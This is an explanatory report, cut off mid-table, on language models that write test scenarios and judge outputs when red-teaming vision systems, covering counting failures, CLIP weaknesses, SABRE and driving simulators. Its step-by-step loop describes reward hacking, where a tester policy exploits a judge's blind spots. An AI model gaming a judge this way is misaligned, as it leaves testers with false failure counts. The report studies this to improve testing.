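# Language models as scenario writers and judges in the testing of vision systems

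## How vision systems are tested and what a language model can take over

A vision system is a program that interprets or produces images. Before people rely on one, its testers need to find out when it fails, usually by running it on many inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to written instructions, for parts of this work. A language model can write the test cases or judge whether the system passed, though the judge is usually a model that also accepts images. In this report, the target model is the system under test, and a scenario is the description of a single test case.

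### Three kinds of target

An image classifier names the object in a photograph; a detector also marks where the object is. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, so that a car might appear on clouds or a truck on the sea. A classifier fails this test when it gives the wrong name. Across 20 classifiers, accuracy on airplanes was 51 percentage points lower in front of buildings than in front of plain grey, but only 4 points lower in front of clouds.

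A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written prompt, and it can draw the wrong number of objects. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked five such models for between 12 and 30 everyday objects and had people count the objects in each image. Depending on the model, between 0% and 21% of the images contained the number requested.

The third kind, the vision-language model (VLM), takes images and text and answers in text. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 VLMs could count the parts of familiar things in normal and altered pictures, such as one of a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 97.5% on the altered ones. In about three quarters of the errors, the model gave the usual number, such as two ears for the rabbit. VLMs also judge other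 systems, so the report returns to this weakness below.

### What a fixed test set misses

The traditional test is a fixed set of images that people have labelled. It is easy to rerun, and every system is tested on the same images. Its weakness is in covering combinations of conditions. In an example from *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026), a lane detector may cope with fog and with motion blur separately but fail when both are present. Three kinds of disturbance at six levels of severity, counting "none" as a level, make 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 conditions, and each requires running the system on a whole set of images. A fourth kind brings the total to 1,296.

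Testers have to test combinations of disturbances because nobody knows beforehand which disturbances act independently. If they all did, testers could skip most of these tests and multiply the results for each disturbance. A classifier that keeps 90% of its accuracy under one disturbance, 80% under a second and 70% under a third would keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, under all three. A collection of ordinary photographs will contain few examples of the rare combinations needed to check whether disturbances are independent.

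### The labelling problem

Testers can generate new inputs for the conditions that the collection lacks, but they then need to know the correct output for each one. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out that if testers had a procedure that gave the correct answer for every input, nobody would need to train a network to approximate it. Asking people to label every generated input costs too much.

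One workaround is to start from a labelled image, change it slightly and assume that the label still holds. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked that assumption for five generators with automated validators and 220 human assessors. They counted an input as valid if a person who knows the domain could confidently give it one of the domain's labels. The automated validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but the inputs did not always keep their original labels. If a generator turns a handwritten 4 into a clear 9, for example, the image is still a valid digit, but a classifier that answers "9" will be marked wrong. Inputs that nobody can recognise also make test results unreliable, and Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, argue that testers should filter them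 out before trusting any result.

Another way is to build the scene from a specification. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, render the inside of a car from a list of settings: seat belt on or off, luggage on the back seat, the driver's expression. The list also provides the correct answers for the test. This works well, but only for scenes that can be made from the renderer's stock of objects and people.

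The remaining option is to have a model, called a judge, score the target's output. A judge can score outputs that have no answer key, but its own mistakes affect the results.

### Failure as a gap between scores

Many outputs are neither right nor wrong outright, so a definition of failure needs a scale. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, give one that covers all three kinds of target. Let *m* be any rule that scores an output, *y*<sub>human</sub> the output people wanted and *y* the output the target gave. Under a set of conditions *C*, the target has failed if

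Δ( *m*(*y*<sub>human</sub>), *m*(*y*) | *C* ) > ε,

where Δ is the gap between the two scores and ε is a threshold of zero or more that the tester picks.

Suppose the prompt asks for six forks and the judge scores pictures from 0 to 10. A picture with six forks would score 10. The target draws seven forks, and the judge scores the picture 7. The gap is 3, so the picture fails if the threshold ε is 2 and passes if ε is 4. The number of failures in a test report therefore depends partly on the tester's choice of ε, and even more on the scoring function *m*. For a classifier, *m* can use existing human labels. A generated picture usually has no reference picture to score, so *m* depends on the judgment of a person or a model.

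### State, action, reward and policy

Once failure can be scored, a program can learn to search for it through reinforcement learning, in which the program tries things, receives a score after each attempt and adjusts itself to raise that score. Researchers used this technique to search for failures before they used language models to do so. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) used it in simulation to find the most likely ways that an aircraft collision-avoidance system could fail to prevent a near miss.

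Four terms describe the set-up, illustrated here with a template from Sagar and colleagues: "Create an image of a [attribute] [profession] brainstorming new ideas in a [place]". The *state* is the situation the tester faces, here the template with its blanks. The *action* is the choice of words for the blanks, such as "unique", "scientist" and "corporate office". The target, the image generator Stable Diffusion, then draws the picture. The *reward* is a number that is high when the picture is bad. The *policy* is the rule by which the tester chooses words for a given template. At first the choices are more or less random, and training shifts them towards words that have earned high rewards.

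Sagar and colleagues had 21 templates and three words for each blank, giving 27 fillings per template and 567 prompts in all. A patient person could generate a picture from every prompt. Learning becomes worthwhile when there are more blanks, or when each prompt needs many pictures because the target's output varies between attempts.

The three researchers based the reward for their classifier tests on the dataset's labels. For the pictures, they first collected 1,000 human ratings of quality and bias, then tried CLIP as a cheaper substitute.

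### CLIP as a measure of similarity

CLIP is a pair of neural networks that learned from 400 million images and captions from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training pushed the two vectors to point in the same direction when image and caption belonged together. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a score for captions:

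CLIPScore = 2.5 × max( cos(*c*, *v*), 0 ),

with *c* the caption's vector and *v* the image's. They multiplied by 2.5 because the raw cosines they saw ran only from about 0 to about 0.4.

Sagar and colleagues inverted the measure to reward dissimilarity, setting the reward at 100 × (1 − cos). If the range that Hessel and colleagues saw holds here, the tester receives around 60 even for an excellent picture. Still, the policy trained on CLIP was similar to the one trained on human ratings, and Sagar and colleagues concluded that CLIP was an effective substitute for people.

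Other evidence is less favourable to CLIP. Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, compared automatic scores with human ratings of pictures made from text prompts. CLIPScore had essentially no correlation with the overall human rating (−0.09), while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, reached 0.39 and human raters reached 0.47 with one another. The text vectors are part of the reason. When Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, changed one spatial relation in a caption, for example "on" to "beneath", the new vector had a cosine similarity of 0.992 with the old one. Changing a colour gave 0.943. Some similarity is expected because their captions were several sentences long, but spatial relations were still harder to recover from the vector than colours when they cut the caption down to the edited sentence. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025)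 also lists word order, negation and counting as weaknesses. A CLIP reward can probably tell a fork from a lemon, but it is poorly suited to checking whether a picture contains six forks or seven.

### The jobs a language model can do

Proposing scenarios is the first job a language model can take over. People wrote the 21 templates above, which contained 61 different words. In *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (2024), the same three researchers had GPT-4o both write the templates and score the pictures.

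Judging outputs is a separate job, and judges differ in what they receive. A text-only judge works from a description of the picture. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2023) built one in *LLMScore* after noticing that CLIP gave similar scores to two pictures for the prompt "A red book and a yellow vase", although one had no red book. Their system passes the picture through a captioning model and a second model that describes it region by region, then gives all the text to GPT-4 to compare with the prompt. GPT-4 can't check details that the descriptions leave out, such as the number of forks if they say only "some forks on a table".

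For some questions, it hardly matters whether the judge can see the image. The judge in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) never receives it, because its task is to compare the wording of descriptions. For most other purposes, a judge that sees the image is the better choice. The one that Ku and colleagues tested receives both the image and the prompt, and must write out its reasons before giving a score. But such a judge is itself a VLM and has the same faults as other VLMs. The models that gave a four-eared rabbit two ears would presumably make the same mistake when judging another system's output.

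The last job is to describe what the failures have in common, because an engineer can do little with an unexplained list of 400 images that the system got wrong. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model receives a description of the task, such as detecting a cat's body, and proposes backgrounds, image qualities and camera conditions that might cause errors. A program can then use these descriptions to retrieve or group images. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a larger VLM that tests a smaller one and keeps a catalogue of its weaknesses, grouped into clusters, each with a severity score and the questions that exposed the weakness.

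### One loop, step by step

Take a text-to-image model as the target and wrong counts as the failure of interest.

1. A language model writes the template "a photo of [number] [object] on a [surface]". The template limits everything that follows. No filling of it will ever show how the target handles negation, and the final report will be silent on the matter.
2. The policy fills the blanks: "a photo of six forks on a wooden table". It might as easily have produced "six pairs of socks", which could mean six objects or twelve. A test without a definite right answer is not valid, whatever the target draws.
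3. The target draws a picture with six forks. The next attempt at the same prompt might show five. For requests above ten, Yue and Vance found that in one model a new random starting point changed the count about as much as a new number in the prompt did. A single picture can be bad luck.
4. A VLM counts the forks and gets five. The picture was right and the judge has called it a failure, which is a false alarm. Had the target drawn seven and the judge counted six, that would have been a miss. Specialised counting software has the same trouble: Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, warn that in crowded pictures a detector's oversights look like the generator's errors.
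5. The verdict becomes the reward, and the policy shifts. Suppose the target miscounts forks and lemons equally often, but the judge loses track of forks that overlap. Forks then earn more reward, and the policy asks for more forks. It has raised the reward by finding a fault in the judge, which is called reward hacking. *Agentic Visual Generation* (2026) recommends measuring a judge's agreement with people both before and after such training, since a policy can search out blind spots that never appeared in the data used to check the judge. The rarer real failures are, the larger the share of false alarms among those reported.
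6. A language model reads the list of failures and writes "the target miscounts cutlery". Nobody has tried spoons, and some of the fork failures were not failures.

An error at step 4 does more harm than it would in an ordinary test, because step 5 feeds it back into the choice of new tests.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Without step 5, the procedure is open-loop, meaning that the scenarios are fixed before testing begins. Step 5 makes it closed-loop by using earlier results to choose the next scenarios. This choice does not require reinforcement learning or a language model. Sorokin and Friedl use a genetic algorithm, which alters and recombines the car interiors on which the target did worst, and they report failure rates up to ten times those of random generation. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a trained question-writer adapts to earlier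 results. People can also close the loop. In Dynabench, which *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) takes as its precedent, they drop the examples that current models handle and add new ones that those models fail.

A high failure rate from a closed loop shows that the search works. It does not measure how often the target fails in ordinary use, because the search is designed to find failures. It also cannot be used to rank two targets fairly, because each will have been given different tests. For this reason, Li used one fixed set of object-and-background pairs for all classifiers.

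Selecting the worst case also inflates the measured loss of accuracy. Li searched 40,320 ways of assigning eight backgrounds to eight objects and kept the one on which half of the classifiers did worst. On the photographs used in the search, that assignment lowered the other classifiers' accuracy by 7.4 percentage points compared with random assignments. The worst of so many options will look bad partly by chance, and after allowing for the search, Li did not count this figure as evidence. Li instead relied on a test with 1,600 new photographs, where the loss was 6.6 points.

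## Language models as writers of test scenarios

Since 2022, researchers have used language models to write test scenarios and describe failures, while relying on people, existing labels or a simulator to decide whether the vision system failed. This avoids most of the problems with using language models as judges, but the tests can still be faulty or miss whole kinds of failure.

### Putting failures into words

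Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) gave an early example in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*. They tested ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They repeatedly prompted a text-to-image model for "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", so they knew the intended label of every picture in advance. They grouped the misclassified pictures by the classifier's wrong answer and by visual similarity, then used a captioning model to describe each group. One caption described a fly in focus on a yellow flower, with a blurred green background.

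Such a caption is only a guess about the cause, so the researchers tested it. They added it to the prompt, generated new pictures and counted the errors again. If *y* is the label, *z* the caption and *f*(*x*) the classifier's answer to picture *x*, the caption describes a weakness when

P( *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* | *y*, *z* ) > P( *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* | *y* ).

Pictures that fit the caption must cause more errors than pictures made from the label alone. The researchers also tried the caption's sentences one at a time, which reduced the long description of the fly to "it is on a flower".

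| Picture | Added description | Any error | One particular error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | green background | 0.11% → 0.64% | snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
| Fly | on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish | in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | chainlink fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |

Some of these errors may belong to the generator. It drew the wrong object about 1.45% of the time for unambiguous prompts, more often than the classifier failed on any of the three plain prompts. Extra detail can make the generator less accurate. When one prompt asked for a salt shaker with a slice of lemon, the picture had the lemon but no visible salt shaker. A picture of a "fly on a flower" might likewise show a bee, and then the classifier would be right. Wiles and colleagues therefore also tried 30 real photographs for each search term, all of which had to contain the right animal.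 The classifier mistook none of the plain flies for bees, but it mistook two of the flies on flowers. For crayfish and chainlink fences, the count rose from zero to four. These numbers are small, but they agree with the results from the generated pictures.

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, gave people a larger role. A user types a topic such as "stop sign" into their tool, AdaVision, which fetches matching images from a collection of five billion. The user marks whether the target passed on a few of them, and the tool then fetches images that resemble the failures. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggests further topics. It is prompted, for example, for conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see, and the prompts include topics on which the target has already failed often. The user decides which suggestions to follow. Users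 found that a commercial object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

The researchers compared AdaVision's topics with those from Domino, a program that clusters a classifier's errors and captions the clusters automatically. They drew new images for every topic and counted failures. A strong classifier, ViT-H/14, failed on 28.5% of the images for AdaVision's topics and on 7% to 9% for two versions of Domino. For ResNet-50, the figures were 56.9% and 20% to 25%. Many of Domino's captions described the pictures in a cluster without naming what had caused the errors. For example, the caption "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" makes sense, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched it.

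It is hard to tell how much GPT-3 contributed to this success. Forty people tried both the full tool and a reduced version. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool, and 12 of them found at least two separate bugs with it, while only one did with the reduced version. But the reduced version lacked GPT-3's suggestions, the automatic labelling and the search for similar images, so this comparison can't separate their effects. In a separate experiment with fixed topics, Gao and colleagues found that searching near earlier failures helped even without GPT-3.

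The language model has a clearer role in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023), which uses a system called MultiMon to test CLIP's text encoder, the half of CLIP that turns text into a vector. MultiMon searches a collection of captions for pairs that have nearly the same CLIP vector but that a second text model rates as different in meaning, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". The search needs no labels. An image generator that relies on CLIP receives almost the same input for both captions, so it will probably draw at least one of them incorrectly. GPT-4 then reads the 150 most similar pairs, describes the patterns in them and writes new pairs for each pattern.

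Working from two caption collections, GPT-4 described 14 patterns, including negation, quantifiers, spatial relations and who does what to whom. To check that these mattered in practice, two of the researchers looked at pictures from four image generators without knowing which method had produced the prompts. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's 100 prompt pairs, compared with 20% when the procedure started from random captions.

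### Changing one thing in a photograph

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) generates counterfactual images, which show the same scene as a real photograph with one thing different. A captioning model describes the photograph, a small language model edits the caption, and an image editor changes the photograph to match. The language model can change the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium, for instance from a photograph to a painting. In one example, the photograph showed huskies pulling a dog sled, and the new caption replaced them with schnauzers. The correct label was still "dog sled", but ResNet-50 no longer gave it.

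The researchers tested four classifiers on 15 ImageNet categories. Accuracy fell by 4.2 to 8.0 percentage points on the edited images. To check whether the image editor had caused the drop by degrading the pictures, they also ran photographs through it without changing the caption. This changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

This control does not cover edits that change the correct label. For example, one category was the space bar of a keyboard, and one edit replaced a typewriter with a stapler, which has no space bar. Prabhu and colleagues used automatic filters against such cases and then asked 15 people about 50 of the edited images. The original label was still plausible for 95% of them. If the other 5% is typical of all the edited images, a classifier that starts at 85% accuracy could lose about 4 points because of changed labels, which is as much as the least affected classifier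 lost. Part of the measured weakness could therefore be an artefact of the test, especially for that classifier, but a sample of 50 images is too small to tell.

### SABRE, a pipeline from 2026

More recent pipelines combine these steps and leave more work to models. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes difficult tests for VLMs. One test measures whether a VLM notices an object that does not belong in a scene.

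1. A person writes the task design. It states what the test should measure, how the images should look and what form the questions should take. For this test, an ordinary scene must contain one expected object, and an edit must replace it with an unexpected one of similar size or shape.
2. GPT-5.4 turns the design into a structured specification with separate fields for the image prompt, the edit, the questions and the answers. In one specification, a roll of masking tape lies on a warehouse shelf, and the edit puts a plain bagel in its place. Software rejects specifications that break the format or reuse an identifier.
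3. Image models draw the warehouse and make the edit.
4. Another VLM, Gemini 3.5 Flash, answers the questions. The pipeline discards the candidates that it answers correctly.
5. People check what remains. They can reject a candidate, correct its question or answer, or have a faulty part of the image redrawn.

The resulting benchmark has 400 cases, split equally into four parts, with 600 images and 1,000 questions in total. The researchers tested six VLMs on it.

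| Part | What the image or question does | Accuracy of the six VLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Context | puts an unexpected object in a familiar scene | 0–10% |
| Texture | gives an object the wrong material, such as a furry mug | 28–52% |
| Attribute | changes the number of parts, such as a chair with five legs | 14–26% |
| Language elicitation | asks about something that the image does not show, such as the contents of a closed box | 11–58% |

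Averaged over the four parts, the scores ran from 17.8% for Grok-4.3 to 31.3% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, with a mean of 22.6%.

The very low scores for context depend partly on the scoring rule. Each case has four yes-or-no questions, two about the image before the edit and two about the image after it, and a model must answer all four correctly. Random guessing would achieve this in 6% of cases, while the six models averaged 4.2%, so their mistakes were not random. Depending on the model, they correctly reported the new object in 52% to 88% of the edited images, but correctly denied that the old object was still there in only 0% to 33%. In the warehouse example, a model making this mistake would report both a bagel and a roll of tape.

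Human review is good evidence that the bagel is in the picture. It is less clear whether people would notice it on their own, because the reviewers had a note on where to look and the VLMs did not. The scenes are also meant to be crowded, with the replaced object taking up little space.

Lan and colleagues also checked whether the scores were low because the images were artificial. They edited 20 real photographs in the same way as the images in the attribute part, and Gemini 3.5 Flash counted the parts correctly in six of them (30%), compared with 26 of 100 generated images. With only 20 photographs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Because both sets were edited in the same way, the comparison also does not test whether traces of the editing misled the model.

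### Driving scenarios

In driving research, a simulator tracks the position of every vehicle, so it can record a collision without a judge. The language model has to turn a description into something the simulator can run, often a program in Scenic, a language for specifying scenes. A Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes (*David vs. Goliath*, 2025), so if it leaves a car's colour or position open, each run can draw a different one. GPT-4 could already write such programs in 2023. In an example from *Dialogue-based generation of self-driving simulation scenarios using Large Language Models* (2023), the description was a single English sentence about a car that goes straight on at a three-way junction and must brake for another car turning left. The resulting program ran in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

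*Realistic Corner Case Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoScenario, which turns crash reports, photographs and dashcam videos of real events into simulated scenes. Models first convert the input into a text description of the road, fixed objects, road users and weather. From this text, they write a road network for the traffic simulator SUMO and code that places everything in the simulator CARLA. The simulators accepted the code for 87% of general scenes, 70% of intersections and 60% of construction zones. Typical causes of failure were a stray "#" in a keyword and a vehicle name written twice. Even code that runs can produce the wrong scene. At intersections, the number and colour of the vehicles matched the description only 65% of the time.

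The evidence that AutoScenario's scenes are harder than ordinary traffic is weak. A driving agent built on a language model crashed in five of 25 runs with AutoScenario and in two of 25 runs with randomly placed vehicles. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size about four times in ten. The surrounding vehicles also followed different driving models in the two conditions, so the scenario was not the only difference. To measure realism, the researchers had a VLM describe the original photograph and the simulated scene, and compared the two descriptions. Overall similarity was at least 0.93 on a scale where 1 means identical, but a detail that the VLM overlooked in both would not lower the score.

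*PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) provides better measurements of validity. Its system produced 193 scenarios that the simulator could execute from 200 plain-language requests, compared with 144 for an earlier system, Scenario Factory 2.0. The scenarios contained 92% to 96% of the cities, road types and vehicles requested. When users asked for changes to an existing scenario, at least 94% of the edits were physically valid, compared with 31% for another earlier system.

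These figures are high largely because the language model writes so little. For a new scenario, it only fills in a form with the place, road types, traffic density, vehicle mix and duration. The roads come from a real map, and SUMO moves the vehicles according to its own rules for following other cars and changing lanes. This prevents impossible movements, but it does not show how often the situation would occur on a real road. The same project lists 2024 work by Aasi and colleagues among the systems that write safety-critical or branching out-of-distribution scenarios for CARLA. Out-of-distribution scenarios are unlike a system's training data, so their realism is even harder to judge.

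PlannerForge also tests motion planners, the parts of self-driving systems that decide where to go. These planners are given the other vehicles' positions in a simulated scene, so they don't need to recognise anything in a camera image. The results therefore show that language models can write runnable traffic scenarios, but not that such scenarios find faults in a vision system.

### Different words, same failure

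Breadth is one attraction of model-written tests, but common measures of it describe the tests rather than the failures they expose. AutoScenario reports wide variation in the numbers of lanes and road users and in the distances between vehicles. Vocabulary is another measure, and the GPT-4o pipeline mentioned earlier used 1,310 different words, compared with 61 in the human-written templates. But a hundred differently worded prompts about cutlery may all expose the same counting fault. Software checks do not solve this either. SABRE's identifiers prevent exact reuse of a specification, but a second one with a bagel and a roll of tape could presumably pass with a different identifier.

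Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, offer a more direct measure. They start from a long list of sentences that describe objects and visual conditions. Let ω<sub>avg</sub> be the target's average score on all images and ω(*s*) its average on the images that fit sentence *s*. The sentence describes a failure if the second number is lower by more than a chosen margin β:

*S*\* = { *s* : ω(*s*) < ω<sub>avg</sub> − β }.

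Suppose that a method for finding failures returns a set of sentences *R*. The share of *R* that belongs to *S*\* indicates how many of the reported failures are real. The share of *S*\* that appears in *R*,

|*R* ∩ *S*\*| / |*S*\*|,

indicates how many of the known failures the method found. The second number matters for coverage, and a tester can't raise it by rewording a sentence already counted.

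Csurka and colleagues tried four simple methods on a model that divides street scenes into regions such as road and pavement. On three sets of test images, the methods found between 4% and 50% of the failure descriptions. This measure counts two sentences about the same fault as two failures, and it can't count a failure that is missing from the original list. The list may come from a language model, and any failures that the language model left out won't lower the score.

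### The pull of the plausible

MultiMon provides the best direct evidence on what a language model can find without help. Tong and colleagues asked a language model to name likely failures of CLIP without showing it any of the caption pairs. The model named only two of the 14 patterns, and the new pairs written from its descriptions succeeded 29% of the time on average. It found the other 12 patterns only after reading the caption pairs. What it found also depended on the source of the captions. It found differences in time in only one of the two caption collections, and differences in number only in the other.

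Today's models would probably name more of the 14, partly because papers such as this one may be in their training data. Their better recall of known weaknesses would be weak evidence that they can guess unknown ones. On the present evidence, the gain in coverage comes mostly from combining a language model with examples of the target's behaviour. Questioners that learn from the target's answers extend this approach.

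An image generator can underrepresent some unusual scenes and overrepresent others. Wiles and colleagues found that ResNet-50 failed on 16% of ImageNet's test photographs of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish, but on less than 1% of the pictures generated from the plain prompts for each. They suggest that the generator produces more typical pictures than a photographer would. For example, a prompt for a lawnmower might almost never produce one falling from the sky, although ImageNet contains such a photograph. Blue crayfish, however, appeared in nine of 100 generated pictures, although only about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue.

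Their search also missed a worse fault than the one it reported. For Persian cats, it identified green backgrounds, where the total error rate was 0.64%. When the researchers themselves tried cats walking in snow, the rate was 8.15%, and the classifier predicted "snow leopard" five times as often as with a green background. A person who sees that mistake might think of snow at once, but the automatic procedure could only describe backgrounds that the generator had already drawn.

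Stereotypes can enter in the same way. In LANCE, changing "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption also made the person muscular and altered their apparent gender, while changing "people" to "athletes" altered someone's apparent race. The 15 raters flagged ethical problems in about 2% of the images they saw, and Prabhu and colleagues removed eight more after inspecting the whole set of 781. Such images are objectionable, and they also spoil the experiment, because if a classifier fails on the lifeguard, the tester cannot tell whether the occupation, the body or the apparent gender caused the failure.

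SABRE avoids the most ordinary scenes by asking the language model for unexpected objects and materials. But a person has to think of that instruction before the model can fill in examples. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers only the task designs that existed when they released it. New designs can extend it, but someone still has to decide what kind of failure to look for.

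### What a filtering model leaves behind

Removing the questions that one VLM can answer introduces a different bias. Suppose that models A and B each fail 200 of 1,000 candidate tests, and that 80 of these failures are the same. If the tester keeps only the 200 tests that A fails, A scores 0% on the final benchmark and B scores 60%, even though both scored 80% on the full set. The filter also removes 120 tests that B fails, so the final benchmark cannot reveal those weaknesses.

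Gemini 3.5 Flash, which filtered the candidate cases for SABRE, scored 22.3% on the final benchmark and between 60.3% and 90.0% on five older ones. The formats differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, and Lan and colleagues say that Gemini's role as the filter partly explains its low score. But the other five models averaged 22.7%, and they should have done much better if the filter had mainly selected weaknesses specific to Gemini. They did do better on the context part, where Gemini got no case right and they got between 1% and 10%, but these scores are all too low for the difference to mean much. Most of the failures therefore seem to be common to current VLMs. Giving all six models a random sample of the unfiltered candidates would show how much the filter lowered each score.

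Keeping only the tests that a filter model fails also raises the share of faulty tests. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates have a wrong answer key, and that the model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly. It will fail 190 of those. If it also correctly rejects all 50 wrong keys, these count as failures too, so the pipeline keeps 240 candidates and the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%.

Something like this may have happened in SABRE before people reviewed the candidates. Gemini was right on 26% of the attribute cases and 52% of the texture cases in the finished benchmark, even though the filter had kept only candidates that Gemini had failed. It may have answered differently on a second attempt. Reviewers could also correct answers and redraw parts of images after the filter had run, and if a correction turned a failure into a pass, the original fault was in the test.

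## An experiment in which GPT-4o writes the prompts and scores the images

In most of the tests above, people, existing labels or a simulator decided whether the target had failed. In October 2024, Sagar and colleagues used GPT-4o to make that decision and trained a tester on its scores. They presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. This is early work, and newer models have long since overtaken both GPT-4o and the target, Stable Diffusion v1-4, which dates from 2022. But the experiment has every part of the closed loop, and readers can use the published figures to check what the training achieved.

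### The first version, with fixed prompts

The project began with a paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, earlier in 2024. There Sagar and colleagues tested image classifiers and programs that summarise text as well as Stable Diffusion. For the classifiers, an action was a combination of rotation, darkening and a change in colour saturation, each at five levels, which makes 125 combinations. The agent, meaning the program that learns to test, received −1 whenever the classifier still gave the right label. For a wrong label it received

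*K* ln( *p* / (1 − *p* + *c*) ),

where *p* is the classifier's confidence in its answer, *K* sets the scale and *c* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With *K* = 1, a wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns 2.2, and one given with 60% confidence earns 0.4. Below 50% the logarithm turns negative, and below about 27% a wrong answer earns the agent less than a right one. The agent therefore learns to look for confident mistakes, and it may steer away from distortions that merely confuse the classifier.

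The human reward for Stable Diffusion's pictures seems to conflict with its stated aim, which was to find the words that gave the worst quality and the most bias. Raters scored each picture for bias (in gender, skin tone, race and so on) and for quality, and the reward was the average of bias × quality. If 10 stands for the highest quality, a picture with a bias of 8 earns 72 when its quality is 9 and 16 when its quality is 2. Unless the raters used the quality scale in reverse, the agent was rewarded for producing biased, high-quality pictures. The CLIP reward measures something different, so the similarity between the two resulting policies is weak evidence that CLIP can stand in for human raters.

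Some of the 21 handwritten templates also make poor tests. One describes a person "cooking in a gourmet kitchen in a" followed by the place, which might be a classroom. Another describes someone exploring a historic site in a corporate office. A generator can hardly satisfy either prompt, so a bad score is weak evidence of a bad generator.

The ICML paper did compare its agent with simpler searches, including random choice. The agent used a deep Q-network (DQN), a learning method described below. In the results table, DQN has a count of 499 for the classifier AlexNet, compared with 33 for random search. For Stable Diffusion, the counts are 85 and 31. Sagar and colleagues conclude that DQN discovers more failures.

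However, the counts are probably not totals. The researchers give computing times for runs of 1,000 attempts. AlexNet gets 43% of undistorted ImageNet photographs wrong, so a random search of that length should produce more than 400 failures. A random search that found only 33 must either have been very short or have been counted in some other way. Most likely, each figure counts the failures for the single combination that failed most often. In that case, DQN returned to one weak spot far more often than random search did, but the table does not show whether it found more weak spots.

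### GPT-4o joins the loop

In the October version, GPT-4o writes the templates, the agent fills in the blanks, and Stable Diffusion generates the picture. GPT-4o then receives the text, the picture and the CLIP vectors of both, and returns a score for how inaccurate the picture is, which is used as the agent's reward.

GPT-4o's templates have a much larger vocabulary than the handwritten ones, but the agent does not control it. The agent chooses only the attribute, the profession and the place, and the maps of failures in the paper have the same three axes. If Stable Diffusion drew hands badly whenever a template mentioned a violin, the violin templates would raise the scores of all combinations a little, and the map would not show the cause. More varied templates do make the average score for "mathematician" less dependent on a few activities. To find failures that come from the activities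 themselves, the researchers would also have to break down the scores by template.

Another difficulty is that gender bias lies in the proportion of men to women over many pictures, but GPT-4o scores one picture at a time. A picture of either a man or a woman is an accurate answer to "a visionary mathematician in a research center". Rewarding inaccuracy therefore does not steer the agent toward a prompt that yields nine men in ten pictures rather than one that yields five.

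Sagar and colleagues do not report comparing GPT-4o's scores with human ratings. They had made such a comparison for CLIP, though only through the resulting policies, and the later *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* supports its automatic verdicts with a human study. Without such a check, it is unclear whether a high score means a bad picture, especially since experiments described below found that GPT-4o makes weak use of images when it judges.

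### Screening the words

Nine attributes, ten professions and ten places give 900 combinations. In a run of 1,000 pictures, the agent would see each combination about once, which is not enough to tell a weak spot from a chance result in a single picture. Four words of each kind give 64 combinations, with about 16 pictures for each.

Sagar and colleagues therefore screen the words before training. Screening comes from the design of experiments, where researchers use it to find the few factors that matter among many. The algorithm assesses the candidate words with GPT-4o's help and removes those that seem to contribute little to failure. The agent then searches only combinations of the remaining words.

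This works if each word has its own effect, more or less regardless of its neighbours. It can go wrong when a word causes trouble only in certain company. The following scores are invented, with higher numbers for worse pictures:

| Profession | Corporate office | Research center | Think tank | Classroom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Mathematician | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
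| Artist | 20 | 20 | 20 | 90 | 37.5 |

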